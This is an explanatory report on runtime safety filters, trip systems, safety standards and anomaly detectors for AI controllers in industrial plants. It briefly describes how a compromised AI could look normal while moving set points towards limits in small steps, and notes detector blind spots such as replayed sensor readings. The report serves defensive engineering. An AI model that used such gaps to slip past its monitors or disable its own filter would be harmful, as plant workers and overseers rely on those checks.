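This shield blocks the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of maximum inflow would raise the level from 93 litres to 99, which is allowed, but from 94 to 100, which breaks the rule. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres. Both limits follow from the rules and the model, so the engineers did not write them down.

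Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. In one, a car learned to drive around a block in a 480-by-480-pixel area, moving 3 pixels at each step. The shield received a signal whenever a wall was less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded controllers for the water tank reached the best policy sooner than unshielded ones, and in a submarine video game the shield prevented every breach without affecting the score.

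The lack of breaches is unsurprising, because a correct shield prevents them by design if the simulator matches the abstraction. The faster learning is more informative, because restrictions might be expected to slow learning. These results do not show how well a shield works when a real plant differs from the abstraction.

A worn valve that lets in 3 litres a second would depart from the model. The shield would open it at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank would need to hold 102. The method used to build the shield counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the shield, because the shield only has to work in plants that match the model. Engineers therefore need a separate alarm for observations that the model rules out.

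The shield also has to stay in place after training. If the learner receives the normal reward whenever the shield replaces a bad action, training does not discourage it from proposing bad actions. An AI that has run with a shield for a year without an accident may therefore be dangerous if the shield is removed.

### Control barrier functions: slowing down near the edge

Simplex leaves the AI in control until the last safe moment and then takes over completely, whereas a control barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently. The control engineer Aaron Ames and his colleagues did much to develop control barrier functions in the 2010s.

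Engineers first define a function h that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. For the vessel, h = 173 − T. The filter then allows an action only if it satisfies this condition:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(present state)

The constant γ is greater than 0 and at most 1. It sets the share of the remaining margin that the plant may use up in one cycle. The inputs are the present state, the AI's action and a model that predicts the next state. The output is the permitted action closest to the AI's:

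minimise (u − u_AI)², subject to the condition on h

At a reading of 163 °C, h is 10. With γ = 0.2, h must be at least 8 after the next cycle, so the temperature may rise by 2 °C. With γ = 1, h only has to stay at or above zero, so the temperature may rise by 10 °C. Full heat adds exactly 10 °C in five minutes, so at γ = 1 the barrier rule gives the same limit as Simplex.

If the AI commands full heat every cycle, with γ = 0.2 and a five-minute cycle, the filter allows a rise of 2 °C in the first cycle, 1.6 °C in the second and 1.28 °C in the third. After ten cycles the vessel is at about 171.9 °C, and it continues to approach 173 °C without passing it.

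The effect of a given γ depends on the cycle length. With a check every minute, full heat can add only 2 °C between checks, so γ = 0.2 would not restrict the AI at 163 °C. The reason is clearer in the continuous form that Hobbs and colleagues use, which requires the rate of change of h plus a term α(h) to be at least zero. If α(h) is a constant a times h, a short cycle of length Δ gives γ = aΔ. An engineer who shortens the cycle must therefore also reduce γ to keep the same behaviour.

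Hobbs and colleagues describe a working example, the Robotarium, a laboratory where outsiders can upload code to control small wheeled robots in a 12-by-14-foot arena. Checking every user's code beforehand would take too long, so a barrier filter prevents the robots from colliding. Like a plant owner with a learned controller, the laboratory's staff must run software they can't fully inspect. But a collision between small robots does little damage, and the robots' simple motion makes the barrier function h easy to find.

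Finding h is the main difficulty on larger systems. For a single temperature limit, h is a simple subtraction, but for a reactor with many interacting variables, finding it can require a research project. The AI's action must also directly affect how fast h changes. If h is the distance to a wall and the controller sets the acceleration, the distance's rate of change at that moment depends only on the current speed, so the basic rule can't be used to distinguish a good acceleration from a bad one. The same problem arises in a vessel whose steam takes several minutes to warm the contents, where h would have to include the jacket temperature. A disturbance can also push the plant into a state where no action satisfies the condition, so the filter still needs a fallback.

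### Predictive safety filters: keeping an escape plan

A predictive safety filter uses the machinery of model predictive control, but only to check another controller's actions. In each cycle it looks for a complete plan whose first step is as close as possible to the AI's action:

minimise (u_0 − u_AI)²

subject to every predicted state staying within limits, every action staying in range, and the final state lying in a region known to be safe

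In each cycle, the checker uses the plant's state, the AI's action and a model of the plant to look for a plan. If it finds one, it outputs the first step and stores the rest. If it can't find a new plan in the next cycle, it carries out the stored steps, so there is always an escape plan that has already passed the check.

If the vessel is at 166 °C and the cycle lasts five minutes, full heat would bring it to 176 °C. The jacket would then heat it above 180 °C, so no plan can start with full heat. At 70% heat, the vessel reaches 173 °C. The jacket then adds 6 °C, and even with the sensor error the temperature peaks at 180 °C before it falls. The filter sends 70% to the heater and stores "heater off" as the rest of the plan.

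The model can also track how much heat is in the jacket, so a predictive filter could allow more heating when the jacket is cold. The other filters in the example always allow for the full 6 °C, even if the heater has been off for an hour. However, a predictive filter must run a search in every cycle, and its model must be accurate over the whole length of the plan. A stored plan can also fail if the forecast behind it is wrong. For example, if the vessel turns out 3 °C hotter than predicted, "heater off" may no longer be enough.

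The table compares the heater settings each method would allow if the AI asked for full heat, with a check every five minutes. For simplicity, the jacket always adds 6 °C.

| Method | Reading 163 °C | Reading 166 °C | Reading 171 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp, 0 to 100% | 100% | 100% (could reach 183 °C) | 100% (could reach 188 °C) |
| Simplex | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Shield, with settings of 0, 50 and 100% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
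| Barrier function, γ = 0.2 | 20% | 14% | 4% |
| Predictive safety filter | 100% | 70% | 20% |

At 166 °C, Simplex would have allowed a request for 70% heat, but it turns the heater off because it checks only the requested action and doesn't search for a better one.

Hobbs and colleagues ran a similar comparison in simulation, with two versions each of Simplex and the barrier filter. An object started at rest, 1.75 units from a wall, and the main controller commanded full acceleration towards the wall. The filters ran checks ten times a second. All four allowed much the same range of positions and speeds. The Simplex versions switched abruptly to full braking, while the barrier versions slowed the object gradually and were slightly more cautious. The test involved one object moving in a straight line with no disturbances, which is too simple to show which method is best for a plant.

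Researchers still disagree about the practical merits of barrier filters and Simplex. Hobbs and colleagues credit barrier filters with eliminating chatter. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter as a problem with these filters, along with the computing load of solving an optimisation in every cycle. The two accounts may differ because the smooth behaviour holds for an ideal filter that acts continuously, while a real computer acts in steps. The 2026 paper favours Simplex where computing power is scarce and deadlines are tight, but its own contribution is a version of Simplex, so its comparison is not neutral. For a vessel whose conditions change over minutes, the computing load hardly matters, and the choice depends more on how well engineers can model the plant.

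### Checking once or checking throughout

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, measured what happens when a filter approves an action at the start but does not monitor it afterwards. They built a checking layer for AI agents that control robots and ran 1,000 randomised trials in simulation. The layer checks each action against written rules beforehand, monitors it while it runs, and can stop it, undo it or call a person.

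The new layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and the rival methods that also checked actions in advance did equally well. When conditions changed after approval, the new layer detected 61.3% of the resulting violations, while the rival methods detected none. The robots continued unsafely in 22.2% of such cases with the layer and in all of them without it.

The remaining 22.2% would be far too high for a hazardous plant. Qin and colleagues did not test a plant controller. Their layer also relies on detecting trouble, whereas the four methods above calculate which states are recoverable. Their result still supports repeating the check in every cycle, as those four methods do. An action that was safe at 163 °C may not be safe two minutes later if the feed has changed.

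### Overruling the pilot

The best-known filter in service, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), overrides human pilots. It entered service on F-16 fighters in autumn 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

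Hobbs and colleagues class Auto GCAS as a Simplex design, with the pilot as the unverified main controller. The system repeatedly simulates its escape manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state and compares the predicted path with a digital terrain map. If the path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system takes over. It always flies the same manoeuvre, a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull-up, and returns control once the aircraft is clear. Engineers could verify this one manoeuvre beforehand, and pilots knew it from their training.

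The developers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. The system must not activate during landing or mid-air refuelling, for example, and pilots can interrupt it or switch it off. To decide how late it should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up. A recovery that starts later than this doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

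One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Similarly, plant operators may well bypass a filter that cuts the heat three times a shift for no visible reason. In the accident that AIChE described, staff had disabled relief valves because they leaked.

The 2016 recovery shows that the method can work outside the laboratory, on a fast aircraft in a real emergency. But one rescue doesn't give a success rate, and an aircraft avoiding the ground has a simpler recoverable set than a chemical reactor. Being able to switch Auto GCAS off also helped pilots trust it, whereas an AI system must have no access to the switch that disables its own filter.

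### Several filters in one plant

A large plant may have a separate filter for each AI system, but actions that pass their own filters can still conflict. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, describe this problem in telecommunications, where one controller saves energy by reducing the resources that another needs for speed. Each decision is reasonable alone, but either can invalidate the assumptions behind the other. The reactor and boiler house in the previous section had the same problem with steam.

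They also caution against relying on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the system, to solve it. A twin can predict the effect of an action, but a further check is needed to determine whether that effect is acceptable under present conditions. For example, a prediction that the vessel will be at 173 °C in five minutes leads to a decision only when the filter compares it with the recoverable set.

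*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* proposes a filter for each component, with contracts between them, and argues that a single large filter around the whole plant is harder to design and verify. For instance, the boiler's filter might guarantee a steam pressure between 9 and 10 bar, and the reactor's filter would use that range in its own calculations. If the boiler can't keep the pressure in that range, the reactor filter's calculations no longer hold.

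Filters can also require conflicting actions. An aircraft might be about to both hit the ground and enter forbidden airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe one system that deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, even though this may take the aircraft into the forbidden airspace. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop. In a plant, cutting the steam may protect one vessel but leave another too cold, so engineers have to rank the dangers in advance.

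### What the guarantees assume

The proofs behind these methods are mathematical, and they apply to a real plant only as far as their assumptions do.

The filter relies on an accurate plant model. The limit of 163 °C assumes that full heat adds 2 °C a minute. If a new product warms at 2.5 °C a minute, a vessel at 163 °C can reach 182.5 °C in the worst case and trip, even though the filter approved every action. Like the AI, the filter is therefore validated only for certain conditions. The untested catalyst in the earlier reactor example could make both wrong at the same time, especially if they use the same model.

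**Disturbances are bounded.** Engineers can allow for disturbances they can't predict if they know their maximum size. If a change in feed can add up to 2 °C before the vessel begins to cool, the limit drops from 163 to 161 °C. In more complicated systems, the filter calculates the range of states that the disturbances could produce and checks that the fallback works for all of them. Assuming a wider bound reduces output, but if the bound is too narrow, a disturbance may exceed it, and the guarantee then no longer holds.

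The checks rely on accurate sensors. If the sensor reads 4 °C low instead of 1 °C, the vessel can reach 183 °C from a reading of 163 °C even though every check passed. The problem is worse if the filter depends on a neural network to interpret camera images or other complex data. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that sensor noise and perception errors carry over into the model of the surroundings that later checks use. They want perception components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail, so that the filter doesn't treat a guess as a fact.

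Hobbs and colleagues also recommend simpler safeguards, such as checking that each component still sends a regular signal and that its readings are plausible. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit could lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore does not act when a system it depends on has failed, and the pilot keeps control. The opposite default is better for the heated vessel, where the heater should switch off if the sensor fails.

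The filter must work correctly and finish on time. A check that takes seven minutes is useless in a five-minute cycle. The filter's software can also contain errors, and so can a second filter added to check the first. Supporters of the Simplex architecture address this by keeping the switching logic simple enough to verify thoroughly. The first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, from the standards body ASTM, builds on Simplex.

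Every method here ends by sending a command and assumes that the actuators will carry it out. If the vessel's steam valve has stuck open, the filter can detect the danger and send the command "heater off", but the temperature will keep rising at 2 °C a minute. Stopping the rise then takes a second valve, with a sensor and logic that don't depend on the filter.

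## Protection that the AI cannot change

If the reactor's steam valve sticks open, neither the AI nor its safety filter can stop the heating, so the plant's separate safety instrumented system must do so. The international standard IEC 61508 sets rules for electronic safety systems in any industry, and a second international standard, IEC 61511, adapts them to process plants such as refineries and chemical works.

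### From the sensor to the valve

The reactor's trip has its own temperature probes, often three, and activates when any two read 177 °C or more. With only one probe, a reading stuck low would disable the trip, and a false high reading would shut down the plant unnecessarily. Two-out-of-three voting tolerates one fault of either kind.

The probes feed a logic solver, a small computer with a very simple program. It compares each reading with 177, counts the votes and controls one electrical output. That output powers a solenoid, which keeps compressed air pushing against a spring to hold a second steam valve open. When the logic solver cuts the power, the air escapes and the spring closes the valve. A severed cable or a blackout has the same effect. The valve then stays shut until a person resets it.

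Faults without symptoms are the dangerous ones. A shutdown valve that has stood open for a year can seize without anyone noticing until it has to close, so staff test it. If hidden faults occur once in fifty years and staff test the whole function once a year, a fault stays hidden for six months on average. The function is then out of action for 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of the time, so it fails on 1 in 100 demands (occasions when the plant needs it to act). Testing twice a year would halve both figures. A full test interrupts production, so many plants also move the valve part of the way between full tests. This reveals a seized valve but doesn't show whether the valve closes tightly.

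### Separate sensors, power and access rights

Suppose the basic controller's probe drifts until it reads 8 °C low. The controller then holds the reading at 170 °C while the vessel is at 178 °C. A trip using the same probe would also receive 170 °C and do nothing, so a single fault would both create the danger and disable the protection against it.

Engineers call this a common-mode or common-cause failure, and it makes a backup less effective. Two layers that each fail on 1 in 100 demands would fail together on 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent. But if one failure in twenty has a cause that disables both layers, they fail together at least once in 2,000 demands.

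To prevent such failures, HSE recommends diverse technology, independent utilities, physical separation, and careful maintenance and testing. Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks*, a forum post that appears to reproduce HSE guidance, also mentions shared wiring routes and shared personnel. A technician who calibrates every probe against the same faulty reference makes them all wrong by the same amount. Duplicating a component doesn't help if the copies share a design fault, and two copies of one neural network will make the same mistake on the same input.

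A separate power supply matters most for functions that need energy, such as starting an emergency cooling pump. The steam valve closes without power.

Access rights matter because anyone who can change 177 to 197 in the logic solver can remove the trip without touching the equipment. Koelemij would bar AI and optimisation systems from changing trip settings or shutdown logic, and from suppressing or bypassing safeguards. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) states that the human oversight the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems includes, where relevant, built-in constraints that the system cannot override. The AI should still read the trip's status, for which a one-way connection is enough, because under the reactor's table of limits the AI is switched off whenever someone bypasses a trip.

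### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 grade each safety function by safety integrity level (SIL). The measure used for grading depends on how often the plant needs the function.

| SIL | Called on once a year or less: chance of failure per demand | Called on more often, or in continuous use: chance of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
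| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A function that fails on exactly 1 in 100 demands is at the top of SIL 1. The rating applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve, so an excellent logic solver can't compensate for a valve that sticks.

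HSE lets designers claim no better than one failure in 100,000 hours for an unrated control system because SIL 1 begins at that rate, as the right-hand column shows. A designer who claimed a lower failure rate would be claiming a safety rating without having done the work for one.

Hardware wears out at random, but a software error causes a failure every time the same circumstances return. Besides failure statistics, the standards therefore cover how people must specify, write, review and test the software. Learned software fits these requirements badly because nobody writes down in advance what each part of a neural network should do.

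### What an AI does to the demand rate

For a function that the plant rarely needs, the accident rate is a simple product:

accidents per year = demands per year × chance of failure per demand

If the reactor needs its trip once in ten years and the trip fails on 1 in 100 demands, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year, or one accident in 1,000 years. HSE's limit for an unrated control system, about one failure in eleven years, gives nearly the same demand rate.

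Now an AI takes over the set point and finds that the reactor makes more product when it runs hotter. Disturbances that used to peak at 173 °C now peak at 177 °C, and the trip has to act once a year. The accident rate becomes 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 per year, or one accident in 100 years. The trip is unchanged and still passes every test, but accidents are ten times as likely. For a company with fifty such reactors, the expected interval between accidents falls from twenty years to two.

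To bring the accident rate back to one in 1,000 years, the company could improve the trip to 1 failure in 1,000 demands, which is SIL 2. That may require a second shutdown valve, better probes or more frequent tests. Lowering the AI's maximum set point is cheaper but gives up some of the extra product that justified using the AI.

The simple product overestimates the accident rate when demands are frequent. With a demand every month, it gives a rate of about one accident every eight years. But hidden faults in this trip occur only once in fifty years, and a working trip stops every demand, so accidents can't happen much more often than once in fifty years. The accident rate then depends mainly on how often the function breaks, which is why the standards use a different measure above one demand a year. An AI that raises demands from one a decade to one a month moves the trip into the other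 column of the table, and engineers need to assess it again.

An AI may also lower the demand rate by keeping the plant steadier than operators do. The owners can't assume this, and waiting for a decade without a trip is a slow way to check it. They can find out sooner by counting how often the temperature passes 174 °C, which should happen more often than a trip.

### Which layers count

Safety engineers often estimate risk by multiplying the rate of a cause by the failure probability of each protection layer after it. Including the AI's own safeguards as layers can make the estimate misleading. For example, if an AI makes a dangerous move once a year, its filter misses one in ten such moves, the operator mishandles one alarm in ten, and the trip fails on 1 in 100 demands, the calculation gives one accident in 10,000 years.

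The multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose the AI, the filter and the alarm all use the same temperature probe, which fails with a low reading once in twenty years. When it does, all three fail together and only the trip can prevent an accident. This one cause then produces an accident every 2,000 years, five times the rate calculated for all causes combined. If the trip used the same probe too, there would be an accident every twenty years.

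The risk calculation should start with the AI as a cause of demands on the protection layers, however well it performs. Its filter counts as a layer only for causes that can't disable both the AI and the filter, so a filter that shares the AI's computer and sensors will get very little credit. A cautious analyst would treat the AI, the filter and the basic controller as one unrated control system and claim no more for the three together than HSE allows for one such system.

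### TR 5469 and its unfinished successor

The main international document on AI and safety functions is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report describes methods but imposes no requirements, and it notes that mature safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it.

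TR 5469 sorts AI by its place in relation to the safety function:

| Usage level | Place of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | In the safety system without automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Used only to develop the safety system, for a function that can decide automatically |
| B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, for a function that cannot decide automatically |
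| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough segregation and control to have no effect on it |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. For Class II, they leave gaps that engineers can fill with further methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. Deep learning models usually fall into Class II or III, although the ordinary code that runs them may be Class I. At Level D, existing standards are enough for every class, and the AI may keep learning while in use. At every other level, the AI must stop learning before it is put into use, and there is no accepted method for using Class III technology safely.

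The example given for Level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The AI that runs the reactor hotter fits that description because it makes the trip act ten times as often. A project team might well call it Level D because it can't change the trip, but to justify that, the team would have to keep the reactor far enough from the limit that the demand rate doesn't change.

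The boundary between Levels C and D is already causing difficulty. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system designed to help operators while a ship takes on compressed hydrogen. The system uses early sensor readings to estimate the size of a leak and forecast how the gas will spread. A conventional emergency shutdown acts independently when the gas reaches the lowest concentration that can burn, about 4% in air. The paper places the system at Level D because the shutdown doesn't depend on it. But the system is meant to lower the demand rate on the shutdown by letting operators act early enough to avoid it, which looks more like Level C.

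For AI that controls equipment, TR 5469 suggests adding a backup without AI, adding a supervisor that restricts the AI to safe actions, or taking a vote among the outputs of several models. The supervisor is the safety filter described in the previous section. TR 5469 cautions that simple limits can confine an AI so tightly that it merely imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for installing the AI.

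The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has the same title, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, and will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. BSI, the British standards body, says in its notice of the proposal, *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI systems*, that the standard is needed because existing safety standards don't cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and the comment period on the draft examples closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft, so plant owners have no finished standard of this kind to follow.

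### The dispute over AI inside the safety function

A thermometer can detect an overheated vessel, but no comparably simple instrument can recognise a person lying behind a pallet in the path of a mobile robot. Flehmig and colleagues accept that conventional safety logic may be unable to handle camera images reliably. If a learned detector would detect nine out of ten such people and nothing else would detect any, refusing to use it would lead to deaths it could have prevented.

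Carmakers have gone furthest in placing safety requirements on the AI itself, because a self-driving car can't do without learned perception. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that the industry's specification ISO/PAS 8800 takes the safety requirements for a vehicle function and assigns some of them directly to the AI system. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes showing compliance as a major hurdle at the higher integrity levels, such as ASIL D, the strictest grade for road vehicles.

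Koelemij argues that AI should be kept out of the protection layers, which should be deterministic, independently validated and separate from anything adaptive or probabilistic. He also argues that no system should be both optimiser and protector. TR 5469 gives technical reasons for caution. Classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence, and test statistics hold only if the test data resemble the data the system receives in use. In an emergency, they may not. For example, a detector that finds 99% of people in clear test images may miss someone trying to escape a room that a leak has filled with steam.

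Researchers have tried several compromises. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies aircraft collision-avoidance systems in which a neural network compresses a very large table of correct advice, and a smaller lookup table supplies the right answer wherever the network is wrong. The combination is correct at every point of the discretized operating domain. This guarantee requires a complete list of correct answers. Nobody has such a list for camera images, so the method doesn't help where the argument for AI is strongest.

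*Taming Silent Failures* proposes a verifiable monitor that detects when the AI has failed and triggers a safe state. Much of the safety case then depends on the monitor. It can work if failures produce a detectable sign, such as an input unlike the training data, but there may be no such sign when the AI misses a person in an ordinary-looking image.

A plant can also let a learned detector order a shutdown but never prevent one. If the detector misses a leak, the conventional trip still works as before. TR 5469 allows for this at Level C, which includes AI that clearly adds risk reduction and whose failure isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The drawback is false alarms, because each needless shutdown costs money and restarting the plant carries risks. Owners also must not later count the detector as a protection layer and use that to justify relaxing the conventional trip.

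In process plants, ordinary instruments can detect many of the main hazards by measuring temperature, pressure, level and gas concentration. The case for putting AI inside the safety trips that use these measurements is therefore weak. It is much stronger for vehicles and mobile robots, where the only alternative may be to keep people out of the area.

### How plants lose the separation

An AI and a protection system that are fully separate in the design may no longer be separate a few years later. Sharing sensors is an obvious way to save money, because the existing sensors' readings are already on the network. In the hydrogen design by Flehmig and colleagues, the AI and the emergency shutdown use the same inputs. The AI can't harm the shutdown by reading its sensors, but a sensor that reads low would both make the AI's forecast too optimistic and delay the shutdown. The two therefore can't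 count as independent layers of protection against that fault.

An AI project also brings new network connections, because the AI needs data from across the site and its supplier may want access for updates. Capula's *Transitioning from OG86 to ISA/IEC 62443* (2026) warns that such connectivity has created risks in equipment not designed for it. Capula, which sells services in this field, also reports that HSE is replacing its own guidance with the international standard ISA/IEC 62443 as the benchmark for enhanced cybersecurity at Britain's top-tier major-hazard sites.

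Technicians need bypasses because they can't calibrate a probe while its reading can trip the plant. But if staff bypass a trip for four days a year, it is out of action for a further 1% of the time, which doubles its chance of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50. If someone forgets to remove a bypass for a month, the trip's average chance of failure for that year is about 1 in 11, which barely meets even SIL 1. Bypassing was routine at the site in the AIChE accident. A bypass that expires automatically and sounds an alarm until someone removes it guards against forgetting, but not against a manager who keeps renewing it.

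Remote write access is the most direct way to lose the protection. Engineers program the logic solver from a workstation, and leaving that workstation connected is convenient. An AI that runs on the same machine, or under an engineer's account, has the permissions of that machine or account. An attacker who cannot reach the trip may still be able to raise the demand on it. Koelemij describes how a compromised AI could appear normal while it moves set points towards the limit in small, plausible steps.

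Many safety controllers have a physical key switch that blocks changes to the program unless a person turns it. In 2017 attackers placed malware, later named Triton, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The key switch was in the position that allows programming. The plant's owners found the intrusion because some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down.

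## Noticing that the limits have been left and handing back control

After a change of catalyst, the reactor's temperature stays normal, so neither the safety filter nor the trip reacts. Engineers need a separate detector that compares current conditions with the conditions in which they tested the AI. They also need to decide what will run the reactor after the detector switches the AI off.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

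The simplest detector is a range check. Feed moisture stayed between 0.1 and 0.4% during the reactor's test, so a reading of 0.5% switches the AI off. Operators can see at once why this happened. But the check misses untested combinations of values that are each within range, such as a hot vessel with a fast feed.

A distance measure can detect such combinations. A common one, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how variables usually move together. For two variables it is:

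d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the distances of the two readings from their averages, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the variables. Suppose ρ is −0.9, because operators ran the reactor cooler when the feed was fast. If the temperature is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the feed rate is 1.5 below, d is about 1.5, but if both are 1.5 above, d is about 6.7. The formula works badly when the data form separate clusters. If a plant makes one product at 150 °C and another at 170 °C, a reading of 160 °C is close to the average and scores as normal, although the plant never runs there.

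Engineers can also train several models on different samples of the same data and measure how far their predictions differ. The predictions tend to differ more where data were scarce. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) applies this method to a learned controller for a simulated local electricity network. A conventional optimiser takes over when the predictions differ by more than a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers collect states in which the controller did clearly worse than a reference controller, then choose a level that nearly all of those states exceed.

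Disagreement between the models might not reveal the new catalyst, because models trained on data from the old one can all make the same wrong prediction if their inputs look the same as before.

Prediction error is a better test for this case. Suppose opening the steam valve by 1% used to warm the reactor by 1 °C and now warms it by 2 °C. The forecast is wrong by 1 °C, which a slightly inaccurate probe could also explain. A cumulative sum makes small errors count if they persist:

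g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − k)

Here e_t is the latest error, and k is an allowance for normal error. If k is 0.5 °C and the error is 1 °C at every check, g grows by 0.5 each time. It reaches an alarm threshold of 3 after six checks, or half an hour if checks run every five minutes. But the error appears only after the valve has moved, so the AI may already have acted on a wrong assumption.

Feedback control can also hide a change. If deposits build up on the heating surface, the basic controller opens the steam valve further and the temperature stays at 163 °C. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure in this way until it is too large to correct. A detector should therefore monitor valve positions as well as temperatures.

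The last group of methods, drift tests, compares a batch of recent readings with a reference batch. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of daily tests in which nothing had changed. The population stability index, which compares how the readings fall into bins, gave a false alarm every day with batches of 50 records, and on 1.6 days on average with batches of 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gave false alarms on fewer than 0.5 days on average at every batch size, and detected up to 90% of the days with real drift. A third test, maximum mean discrepancy, gave equally few false alarms but detected almost nothing. Singh used census records drawn at random, whereas plant readings taken five minutes apart resemble one another, so 200 of them carry less information.

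### Detection rates on plant data

Researchers have mostly tested detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant, but the results look much worse on real equipment. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, compared 30 methods on the simulator and on data from a pilot distillation plant. Their measure was F1, which combines the share of faults a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The average was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the real data, and no method scored above 0.718 on any of the three real datasets.

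Hartung and colleagues attribute the drop to faults that develop gradually, controllers that mask them, and sensor noise 5 to 20 times higher than in the simulator. Waiting for more evidence makes an alarm more reliable, but these faults develop over 10 to 60 minutes, so waiting uses up much of the time available to respond. Even 0.532 may be better than the detectors would achieve in practice, because faults took up at least a quarter of the test data. Where faults are rarer, a larger share of the alarms will be false.

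F1 also gives little indication of how many alarms operators would have to handle. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, fixed the false-alarm rate at 0.1% in advance. With a check every 30 seconds, that allows about three false alarms a day. Blakely added artificial disturbances, such as drifting sensors and small set-point changes, to recorded data from the Tennessee Eastman simulator and a real liquid-sodium test loop. The table shows results for moderate disturbances that stayed within each channel's permitted range.

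| Detector | Simulator, 7 kinds of disturbance | Real loop, 9 kinds of disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Best classical statistical method | Flagged all altered readings in 6 | Flagged all altered readings in 7 |
| Best neural network | Flagged at least 79% in 3 | Never flagged more than 12% |

No method detected an attacker replaying old sensor readings in place of live ones. A plain range check on the real loop never gave a false alarm, but it typically detected nothing until the disturbances reached the most severe level, and then it detected only about 11% of the altered readings.

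The two studies had different results for neural networks, which beat the classical methods only in the distillation data. One possible reason is that Hartung and colleagues tuned each method to each dataset, while Blakely used one configuration throughout. The faults also differed. Blakely's sodium loop ran almost entirely at steady state, and Blakely expects neural networks to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change product. A plant owner can't choose a detector from either ranking without testing it on the plant's own records.

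It also makes sense to combine detectors that measure different things. In Blakely's test, a detector based on how fast readings change rated sensors frozen at a wrong value as steadier than healthy ones, while detectors based on the level of the reading caught them almost perfectly.

The longest record comes from the French electricity company EDF. Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues (2026), in *What Streaming Anomaly Detection Finds (and Misses) in Industrial Time Series*, ran 29 detectors on 25 years of hourly data from a nuclear site where leaves in the river water can clog the cooling intakes. Clogging had caused 20 automatic reactor shutdowns in six periods. Most detectors found the obvious clusters of events but rarely the isolated ones. Many also raised alarms during planned shutdowns in 2012 and 2013. These were false alarms for clogging, but they would have been correct as warnings that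 the plant had left the conditions covered by an AI validated only in steady running. EDF has not put any of the 29 detectors into operation.

Attack detection has similar gaps. On recordings from an industrial control testbed, the system in *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026) caught 35% to 80% of the attacks in each file, averaging 57%. It kept false alarms low by waiting for sustained evidence, which delayed its alarms.

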